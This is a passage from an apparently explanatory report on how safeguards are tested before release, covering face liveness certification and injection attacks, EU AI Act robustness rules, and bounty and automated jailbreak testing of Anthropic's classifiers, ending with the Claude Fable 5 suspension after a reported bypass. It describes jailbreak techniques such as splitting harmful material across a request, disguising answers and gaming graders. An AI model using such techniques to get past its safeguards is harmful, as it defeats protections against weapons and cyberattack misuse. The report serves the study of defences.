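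A pass also leaves room for sampling error, since ten successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 12%. FIDO allows for this error when judging how often a system wrongly rejects genuine users. The upper end of an 80% confidence interval for that rate must be below 7%, or 5% at the higher level when the system reads the reference photograph electronically. For attacks, FIDO uses only the measured rate. It expects developers to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by chance. A system that accepted 4% of every type of attack in the long run would exceed the overall limit in nearly half of all tests.

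The limits apply to single attempts, but an attacker can usually try again. FIDO requires face verification systems to stop after five tries. If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 30% of the time. Android allows up to 20 failed tries on a Class 3 sensor before it asks for a PIN or password, which would raise the attacker's success rate to 77%. As with prompt injection, repeated tries are not independent, so these figures are a rough guide.

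### How far the tests adapt

Both schemes adjust their attacks to the product. FIDO laboratories must tailor four of the eight Level B attack types to the technology under test. Under Android's protocol, the tester first moves each kind of copy around the phone in steps of 10 degrees to find the position that unlocks it most reliably, then makes all the attempts that count from there. The protocol requires at least ten faces and ten attempts on each. It recommends many more, enough for a margin of error of five percentage points, which takes about 32 hours with ten people. A measured rate of 7% would then mean a true rate between 2% and 12%.

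But FIDO requires the laboratory to give the developer its recipes and materials well before the test. This helps developers prepare and makes disputes less likely, but it also lets them tune a detector to the 14 attack types that will decide the result. A laboratory could check for this by adding a few types the developer hasn't seen, much like the secret half of a malware test.

### What a laboratory pass covers

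iBeta's *Rank One PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023) is an example of the evidence a buyer might receive. iBeta, a testing laboratory, tried 150 attacks of each of five types on liveness software from Rank One Computing, and the software caught all 750. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the miss rate is at best 2% for each type.

The laboratory set the pass threshold. According to iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), a product could miss up to 1% of attacks at this level and still pass, and each attack type could use up to $300 of material. Typical attacks used silicone, latex or resin masks, or 3D animation software. The 1% limit was stricter than FIDO's 7%, but the test covered only 5 attack types, compared with FIDO's 14.

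The letter applies to version 2.60 of the software on a Samsung Galaxy S20+ 5G. A new version, or the same version with a different camera, could do better or worse. iBeta also tested genuine users but put the false positive rate in a separate report, which the buyer also needs to see.

### Government tests

US agencies have run the same tests on many products, which makes the products easier to compare. In September 2023 NIST published Ngan, Grother and Hom's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a test of software meant to detect attacks without asking the user to do anything. According to Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*, 45 developers submitted 82 algorithms. NIST tested them against impersonation, in which the attacker tries to look like someone else, and evasion, in which the attacker tries not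 to look like himself.

Results depended heavily on the type of attack. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that ID R&D's algorithm missed almost no printed photographs or screen replays. Realistic silicone masks were much harder to detect without rejecting genuine users. Only three algorithms had a false positive rate under 5% in that part of the test, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*, which gives 5% as the highest workable rate in service.

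In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), the Department of Homeland Security tested 12 passive liveness detection systems, which need no action from the user, and six active ones, which do. Paravision, one of the companies that took part, says the test used 645 volunteers, three phones and three classes of attack. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the department's limit on false positives, but only one met its limit on missed attacks. Of the active systems, two met the limit on false positives and three met the one on missed attacks.

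The successful passive system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3% of attacks, wrongly flagged 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Another active system caught every attack but exceeded the 5% limit on false positives by about one percentage point, so a gate based only on missed attacks would have ranked it first.

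The department kept the products anonymous, and mainly the successful companies have announced which system was theirs, so outsiders can't check how many of the failing systems held laboratory certificates. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* calls a laboratory pass a baseline and recommends RIVR as the guide for buyers. Paravision did best in RIVR and has an obvious interest in that view, but a buyer does learn more from a test of 18 products under the same conditions than from one product's pass.

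Good results don't always carry over to another test or another phone. Idemia's system caught every attack in an earlier Homeland Security test with 661 volunteers, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, but had a 3.3% miss rate in RIVR, possibly because the version or the attacks were different. Another system in the earlier test also caught every attack, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. It met a 3% limit on false positives on two Android phones but not on an iPhone 14.

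### False video that bypasses the camera

All of these tests place something in front of a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker instead feeds an image or video into the software as if the camera had just recorded it. The input shows no mask edge or screen glare, because no mask or screen was there. A liveness detector that caught every physical copy in the laboratory may still accept an injected video, and testing more physical copies would not reveal the problem.

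Allgrove, of the testing laboratory Ingenium, considers defences against physical copies "fairly mature". He says in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* that injection attacks are the industry's main fear in 2026.

FIDO's certification barely tests for injection of false data, because the laboratory only checks the developer's documentation of its protections. The FIDO Alliance says that in future versions the laboratory may also try to break through those protections. Android has a stricter rule for Classes 2 and 3, which requires that an attacker be unable to inject false data even after taking over the phone's operating system. A phone maker can meet that rule by isolating the camera's data in protected hardware. A bank that checks customers remotely has less control, because its customers use many kinds of phones and computers.

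Injection attacks also need a different kind of test. Hughes, quoted in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, explains that biometrics specialists estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, while security specialists ask "did I get in or not?" If a tester breaks in once in 1,000 attempts, the success rate is 0.1%, but the method that worked may work every time from then on, so one success can be enough reason to hold a release.

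A European specification for injection tests, CEN/TS 18099, is already in use. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in mid-2025, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels up biometric injection attack detection certification*. ISO/IEC's proposal, *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers ways to detect the attacks, reduce the risk and plan a test. The European specification also limits false positives to 15%, according to iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification and reports 1.3% for its own product. A product could meet the specification while turning away one genuine customer in seven, so a bank would probably want to set a lower limit.

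### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it for as long as they are in use. In practice, this involves several duties:

- On accuracy, the provider, usually the developer, must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use.
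- On robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later training.
- On cybersecurity, the provider must protect the system against people who try to alter its behaviour, including, where appropriate, through adversarial examples or corrupted training data.

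The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy, a perturbation budget or a maximum attack success rate. As Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Vagueness*, the Act acknowledges that benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness still need work, and the European Commission is to encourage their development.

High-risk systems include many used in education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary spam filter is not included. The Act's remote biometric identification category excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so Article 15 will usually not apply to a bank's selfie check.

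The article works as a release gate for the systems it covers. Before selling a system in the EU, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For many systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting standards were late. Providers should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to their system.

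### The missing standards

The EU intends harmonised standards to supply the technical detail. Providers don't have to follow them, but authorities presume that a system meeting such a standard complies with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request to write them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In late 2025 Tamponi and colleagues counted 15 published documents and 25 ongoing projects in the work programme, and reported that the bodies expected to finish in early 2026. Few of the published documents dealt with robustness, and some were international documents that the European bodies had adopted.

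The main documents on robustness belong to the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers neural networks. Part 1, which the European bodies have adopted, is an overview of three kinds of assessment:

- Statistical methods measure how far performance drops on altered inputs.
- Formal methods prove that certain changes cannot alter the output, as in certified robustness for image classifiers.
- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

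Part 2 describes formal methods in more detail, but the European bodies had not adopted it when Tamponi and colleagues wrote. Tamponi's team expected a planned Part 3 to cover adversarial attacks and distribution shift. The series gives developers a shared vocabulary and a choice of methods, but they still have to decide whether a drop of, say, five percentage points is acceptable. The series also focuses on neural networks, which leaves out the tree-based models that did best in the intrusion tests.

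Suppose the depot's parcel filter counted as high-risk. One provider might darken some X-ray images, find that accuracy falls by two points and call the filter robust. Another might run PGD on a similar filter, find that accuracy falls by 40 points and call it fragile. A buyer comparing the two reports would learn almost nothing about which filter was better, because the providers measured robustness in different ways.

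### Context or fixed numbers

Tamponi and colleagues argue that one standard for all AI systems can't solve this problem, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A tester has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes the system should withstand, and both depend on what the system is for, the data it uses and the kind of model. For example, a filter that selects videos for children and a shop's system for spotting thieves need different metrics, and therefore different limits. For the filter, letting a harmful video through is worse than excluding a good one, while the shop may accept extra false alarms to catch most thieves.

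The main example compares tests of two medical classifiers. One classifier looks for kidney cancer in tissue images, and researchers tested it with adversarial attacks that included PGD and AutoAttack. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and researchers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American ones. Both teams compared AUROC before and after the images changed, but the tests measured quite different abilities.

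The example also shows a danger in leaving the choice to developers. The tissue classifier also had to work on images from a different source, and someone could tamper with a chest X-ray. The different tests may partly reflect what each team wanted to study. A developer with a product to sell could similarly argue that only the changes its classifier handles well are relevant.

Tamponi and colleagues want to reduce this freedom with several layers of standards. General standards would define terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the relevant changes and recommend tests. The standards bodies would also maintain a public collection of methods and benchmarks, and developers could propose additions to it. This could keep the advice up to date, but the proposal doesn't supply pass thresholds, so someone would still have to set them for each field.

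The case for fixed numbers is that they make results comparable and can be enforced, since an inspector doesn't have to argue about what "appropriate" means. A mediocre limit can therefore be more useful than a well-reasoned principle that nobody can check. The Commission's research centre, in a report that Tamponi and colleagues cite, asks for a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can be both prescriptive and clear.

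Liveness certification shows that numerical limits can work within one field, though a single limit for every classifier would make little sense, since a 7% miss rate means something different for masks, tumours and parcel bombs. FIDO sets stricter attack limits for remote identity checks than for some login devices, and it specifies the number of people, attack types and attempts. This is close to the field-specific standard that Tamponi and colleagues propose, with limits added. Agreeing on limits is harder in fields where testers don't yet have an established list of attacks.

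Fixed numbers also need careful drafting. For BioLevel 2 authenticators, the FIDO Alliance's table limits the rate of accepting the wrong person to 1%, but the text limits it to 1 in 10,000. The table is probably right, because the test for that level uses only 25 people, far too few to establish the lower rate.

### What developers, buyers and attackers get

A developer who wants a FIDO certificate knows how many errors the laboratory will allow and can estimate the chance of passing. However, effort spent on other attacks, such as injected video, counts little toward the certificate. Article 15 of the EU AI Act lets a developer concentrate on the risks that matter most for its product, but the developer can't be sure that an authority will accept its choices. Careful testing may also cost more than a competitor's superficial assessment.

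A buyer can compare certified liveness detectors that passed the same test, after checking the version, device and false positive rate for each. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and keep the system robust. That duty continues after the sale, whereas a certificate covers only the version tested. But to compare two products under Article 15, the buyer may have to run its own tests or write limits into the contract.

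An attacker can read FIDO's published rules and see that laboratories test physical copies of a face far more thoroughly than injected video. Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives attackers no such guide, but it also doesn't guarantee that anyone has tried a particular attack. A bank could address both weaknesses by requiring a FIDO certificate, hiring its own testers to attempt injection, and delaying the release if they find an attack that works repeatedly.

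## How Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers were tested before use

Anthropic itself chose the tests and defined failure for the classifiers that guard its Claude language models. These classifiers check a user's request and the model's answer, and block content that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse such requests, but a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past that training, can make it answer anyway.

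*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which used two classifiers. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier scores the answer while the model is writing it. After each word or part of a word, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if that estimate passes the decision threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a final check.

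### Training data from a written list

Both classifiers learn from examples that language models write by following a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is permitted and forbidden. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account for the public, gives the example of permitting recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

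A model without safety training writes requests for every category on the list, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Software creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The developers also add ordinary harmless questions to limit false positives. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and generate new data, which is much faster than collecting real examples.

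The permitted half of the list serves the same purpose as the harmless contrasts in HateCheck. A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could learn to block chemistry in general. However, a danger left off the list will be missing from both the training data and any test generated from the list, and attackers can find such gaps.

### A prototype and a later version

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system in different ways, and summaries often conflate the results. The prototype withstood human attackers but refused far too many requests to be usable. The later version had an acceptable refusal rate, but they tested it only with synthetic attacks.

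| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Main test | 183 active human attackers | Thousands of synthetic jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attempts succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |
| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% of all traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
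| Extra computation | High | 23.7% |

### Why the bar was every question

For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It gave them ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if one technique got detailed answers to all ten.

This standard follows from the threat model. Sharma and colleagues worried mainly about people without expert training who want to carry out a long technical process. They can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they need a method that works reliably. They also need help with most of the steps, and general knowledge is not enough for any of them. A technique that gets one answer and then fails leaves them stuck at the next step.

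The paper illustrates this with a simple model of a multi-step process. The most successful attacker in the test got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so the model assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If partial answers were useless and the steps were independent, an attacker would get through ten steps about 0.6% of the time. Neither assumption is realistic, and an attacker can try again or look elsewhere for a missing step. The calculation also assumes that the attacker is a novice. For a trained chemist who lacks only two steps, a jailbreak that answers two questions could be enough, but the test would count it as a failure.

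The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses a lower threshold than Anthropic, counting a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of attempts in at least one domain. A technique that got answers to nine of Anthropic's ten questions would probably be universal by that definition but not by Anthropic's.

### What the attackers managed

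An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for harmful detail as the unguarded model's. None of the attackers' 113 reports reached that level on all ten questions, though nine did so on more than six. No report matched the unguarded model's full detail on more than five questions.

Anthropic estimated the attackers' effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours participants reported. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" Anthropic usually quotes is close to the bottom of the range. The attackers knew how the system was built, and after a first submission they learned which answers had passed and could try once more. This made the test adaptive and, in one respect, harsher than real life, where a novice would have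 no grader to give them this feedback.

Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grader than by getting past the classifiers. Some attackers reworded a question until it looked innocent, and others drew out very long answers that earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues believe the grader scored many of these answers far above their real usefulness. That is plausible, but it also means the grader was measuring something other than danger, so it could have underrated some answers as well as overrated others. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes more generally that automated graders define success differently, so one may accept an answer that another rejects.

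One report did look like a universal jailbreak. A programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens (the units of text a model writes) after the output classifier flagged the answer. Anthropic excluded the report because the classifier had worked. A real attacker would still have received the text, so a release gate has to test the whole system in the form users will get.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the attackers' prompts with parts of the system removed. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with only its ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers only 16% of the time, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much to disguise them.

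### The later version's automated tests

To test the later version, the team combined known jailbreak techniques, including some its own testers had discovered, into prompts targeting ten questions about chemical weapons. It discarded prompts that failed even against an unguarded model, which is why the success rate without classifiers was as high as 86%. The main results come from 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. No single technique got answers to all ten questions, but 4.4% of the attempts, or about 250, succeeded.

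The developers chose the pair of decision thresholds, one for each classifier, that caught the most jailbreak attempts while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of refusals in longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Looser limits of 5% applied to single questions from WildChat and to a set of harmless requests that look harmful. If the final test included the jailbreak attempts used to choose the thresholds, the 4.4% figure makes the classifiers look slightly better than they are, though tuning only two thresholds leaves little room for overfitting.

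On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was not statistically significant. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so students and chemists would be affected more than the average user.

The team also used the improved methods to retrain the classifiers on the prototype's broader list. This system refused about 1.74% of real traffic and did better than the prototype against a sample of the old attacks. But the attackers had developed those prompts against the prototype and had not adapted them to the new system.

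### The public trial

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. The trial had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. On the third day, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody cleared every level in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, which required feeding in parts of the answer for the final question. The other two had answered the questions without any one technique that worked on all of them. Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total.

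Anthropic counts 339 participants and about 3,700 hours, but these figures include only people who passed at least one level. Overall, 13,960 people spent a combined total of more than 10,000 hours trying the system. The smaller figures are a better measure of skilled effort, although they leave out anyone who tried hard without passing a level.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours of private testing, while participants in the public trial found one in 3,700 hours. These results are compatible. If discoveries occur at random and at a constant rate per hour, then by the rule of three the private result rules out only rates above about one per 1,600 hours. At one per 3,700 hours, a test as long as the private one would still find none 28% of the time. The systems also differed, since the prototype used in the private test refused nearly half of all traffic. The public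 trial mainly showed that a small team could find a universal jailbreak against this kind of system in a week.

The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. They could see at once whether the grader had accepted an answer, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in service it could watch for users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness. The grader also made errors, returning refusals instead of grades for about 1% of submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one level short.

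### The second generation

Further attacks on the first-generation design revealed two kinds of weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces both to reading requests and answers separately. Some attacks spread harmful material through a long request in pieces that looked harmless alone. In others, the answer was disguised so that only someone who had seen the request could tell what it meant.

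Exploiting either weakness made the model less useful to the attacker, because a model makes more mistakes when it has to work through a disguise. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, and 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, since the drop varied so much that someone could probably find an attack with a smaller one.

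Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request that produced it. It needed 50% more computation than the old pair, so they split the work into two stages. A classifier that uses less computation checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

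In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the numbers inside Claude as it writes. Claude has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computation is roughly 1%.

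### Counting vulnerabilities

Human attackers tested four systems in turn, trying to get answers to eight target questions for prizes that rose to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities rather than reporting only whether anyone got all eight answers. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got answers to more than five questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. They divided the count by the number of queries the attackers sent, because some systems were attacked for much longer than others.

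| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Computation, relative to first generation | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

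The last system has the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but only one was found. If it were as easy to break as the first-generation system, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were only as good as the exchange classifier, that chance would be close to 50%. The last system certainly saves computation. It is probably more robust than the first-generation system, but the tests don't show that it is more robust than the two systems in between.

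The rate also depends on how people attack. Someone who sends thousands of automated variations adds many queries but perhaps little ingenuity, which makes the system look stronger. Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the two later systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed the attackers sample questions with their marking schemes, and paid more for complete and detailed results.

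Discovery time measures how long the successful attackers worked. Against the rebuilt first-generation system, attackers found four jailbreaks that got every question answered at half detail, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The final system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system went as long before its first vulnerability was found. But the first discovery tends to come sooner when more people are trying, and the final system received the fewest queries of the four.

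The attackers spent a combined 1,736 hours on the final system. A company deciding how many testers to hire would want that total, but the 30 hours are more relevant to a skilled attacker who can already do what the best tester did.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from only 5,000 conversations and a different list of forbidden content. The rebuilt first-generation system is a closer comparison. Its refusal rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

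### How far the results reach

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours. By the rule of three, this result rules out a discovery rate above one per 580 hours for attackers like these. This bound is weaker than the prototype's because the test was shorter.

These results may not hold for other kinds of attackers. Anthropic selected the first group partly for ethical judgement, and a bounty hunter may stop when the likely prize no longer justifies the time. Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe that matched an unguarded model on every question. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote. Four months after their paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain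 Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that an automated attack got past the deployed biology classifier on at least 92% of test prompts for each of three Claude models, with little loss of capability.

The bounty results are still accurate despite these later breaks. They measure how many hours a certain kind of attacker can work without success, and the developers had written from the start that further testing would probably expose weaknesses. For a release decision, the results support the claim that casual and moderately skilled attackers will mostly fail. They are poor evidence about a well-funded group with its own software, which falls outside the threat model of a lone novice.

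The evidence also covers only the subjects on the list. Anthropic later built classifiers for cybersecurity, which needed their own tests. In Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic, these classifiers pass flagged requests to a weaker model. It is harder to define which requests to forbid in cybersecurity because the same request can come from an attacker or from someone defending a network.

### What OpenAI and Google report

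OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model with its production classifiers switched off. Its fixed attack set covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, and half the prompts come from an automated attacker that was not used in training. A separate test uses attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI reports those results by number of attempts, and the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This accounts for repeated attempts more directly than Anthropic's vulnerability rate does. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI says the model refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor 59%. None of these figures measures the classifiers, while Anthropic's mostly do, so comparing them can't establish which company's product is harder to misuse.

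Google (2026) describes its approach in more general terms, listing large-scale evaluations, red-teaming and safety filters outside the model in its yearly report on responsible AI. AI News adds that Google DeepMind uses expert red-teaming and randomised trials to judge how much its Gemini models could help someone misuse biology, and plans further work with partners on preventing jailbreaks. These descriptions cover only the kinds of test used, so they can't be compared with a rate per thousand queries.

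OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than before and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. SecureBio, an outside tester, had found a similar problem before the November 17 release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same model with different safeguards switched on. With the biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening for dangerous biological orders. SecureBio reported this on October 30, OpenAI supplied new versions a week later, and the updated model refused every such request. The system had always refused these requests with the classifiers on, so testing only the complete product would have missed the fault.

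## Claude Fable 5: a model suspended after a reported bypass of its classifiers

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. It also released another form of the same model, Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Three days later the US government restricted both, after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier.

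The classifiers restricted a highly capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test in which a model must write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for the Firefox browser. Without safeguards, the new model succeeded in 88.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model then open to the public, succeeded in 8.8%.

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers use the same two stages as Anthropic's second-generation jailbreak classifiers. When they flag a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead of Fable 5. On an exploit-writing benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody was trying to disguise those attempts, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifiers would catch attackers.

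### Tests before release

For the adversarial tests, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or creating ransomware. Older Claude models could usually complete them, so a failure would suggest that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be unbreakable. This expectation is the closest thing to a pass threshold in the system card.

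| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, later some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
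| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five on another | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

Another outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The UK institute developed its own attack and got answers to single harmful questions within hours. The partner's 0% compliance rate therefore applies only to the 30 known methods and doesn't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker.

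The bug bounty's 100,000 attempts are weaker evidence than they appear. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak rule out only a discovery rate above about one per 330 hours. Anthropic also lists as limitations that participants lacked the access needed to automate their attacks and could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

The automated attacker, which could backtrack, completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards. It completed 5% on Fable 5, a large improvement. Anthropic attributes the remaining successes partly to tasks that were simple and had legitimate uses. However, Anthropic had trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated attackers. If the same program supplied both the training data and the test, the 5% probably understates how often an unfamiliar attacker would succeed.

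The UK institute was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale, and Anthropic released the model knowing that experts could get single answers past the classifiers. Fable 5 could not have passed a release gate that allowed no bypasses, only one that tolerated small bypasses and tested for universal ones.

### The safety margin

Much cybersecurity work is dual use, meaning it can help an attacker or a defender. Anthropic later published the four categories the classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

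| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit writing, finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
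| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, with some false positives |

In the high-risk category, a legitimate request differs from a criminal one mainly in who is asking and whether the target's owner has agreed. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check either. Anthropic blocks the whole category until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users.

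The blocked requests in the low-risk category are part of what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to flag requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model.

A margin reduces ordinary misses and can also stop some jailbreaks. Suppose the depot's filter flags parcels that score above 0.5, and a smuggler packs parcels in a way that lowers any score by 0.3. A pistol that would have scored 0.7 now scores 0.4 and gets through. If the depot lowers the threshold to 0.2, the filter still flags the pistol. The smuggler's packing then helps only with items that would have scored 0.5 or less, mostly items such as toy pistols and kitchen knives.

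The margin works only if the disguise has a limited effect. A pistol packed to look like a book, and so scored at 0.05, gets past either threshold. Anthropic accordingly distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which reach only into the margin; narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of such behaviours. The margin defends against minor jailbreaks but gives much less protection from a technique that hides what a request is for.

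Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them in order to release the model's other abilities. The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes this decision easier to defend, because an answer from a somewhat weaker model does less harm than a refusal. Dalvi and colleagues derived a rule for spam filters under which a classifier should flag more readily when a false positive does less harm.

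### The export order

The first public claim of a bypass, which was unrelated to Amazon, came shortly after the release, when a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently discussing explosives, cyberattacks and other sensitive subjects. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already in public sources. It also said that Pliny had only overcome the model's own refusals and had not bypassed the separate classifiers.

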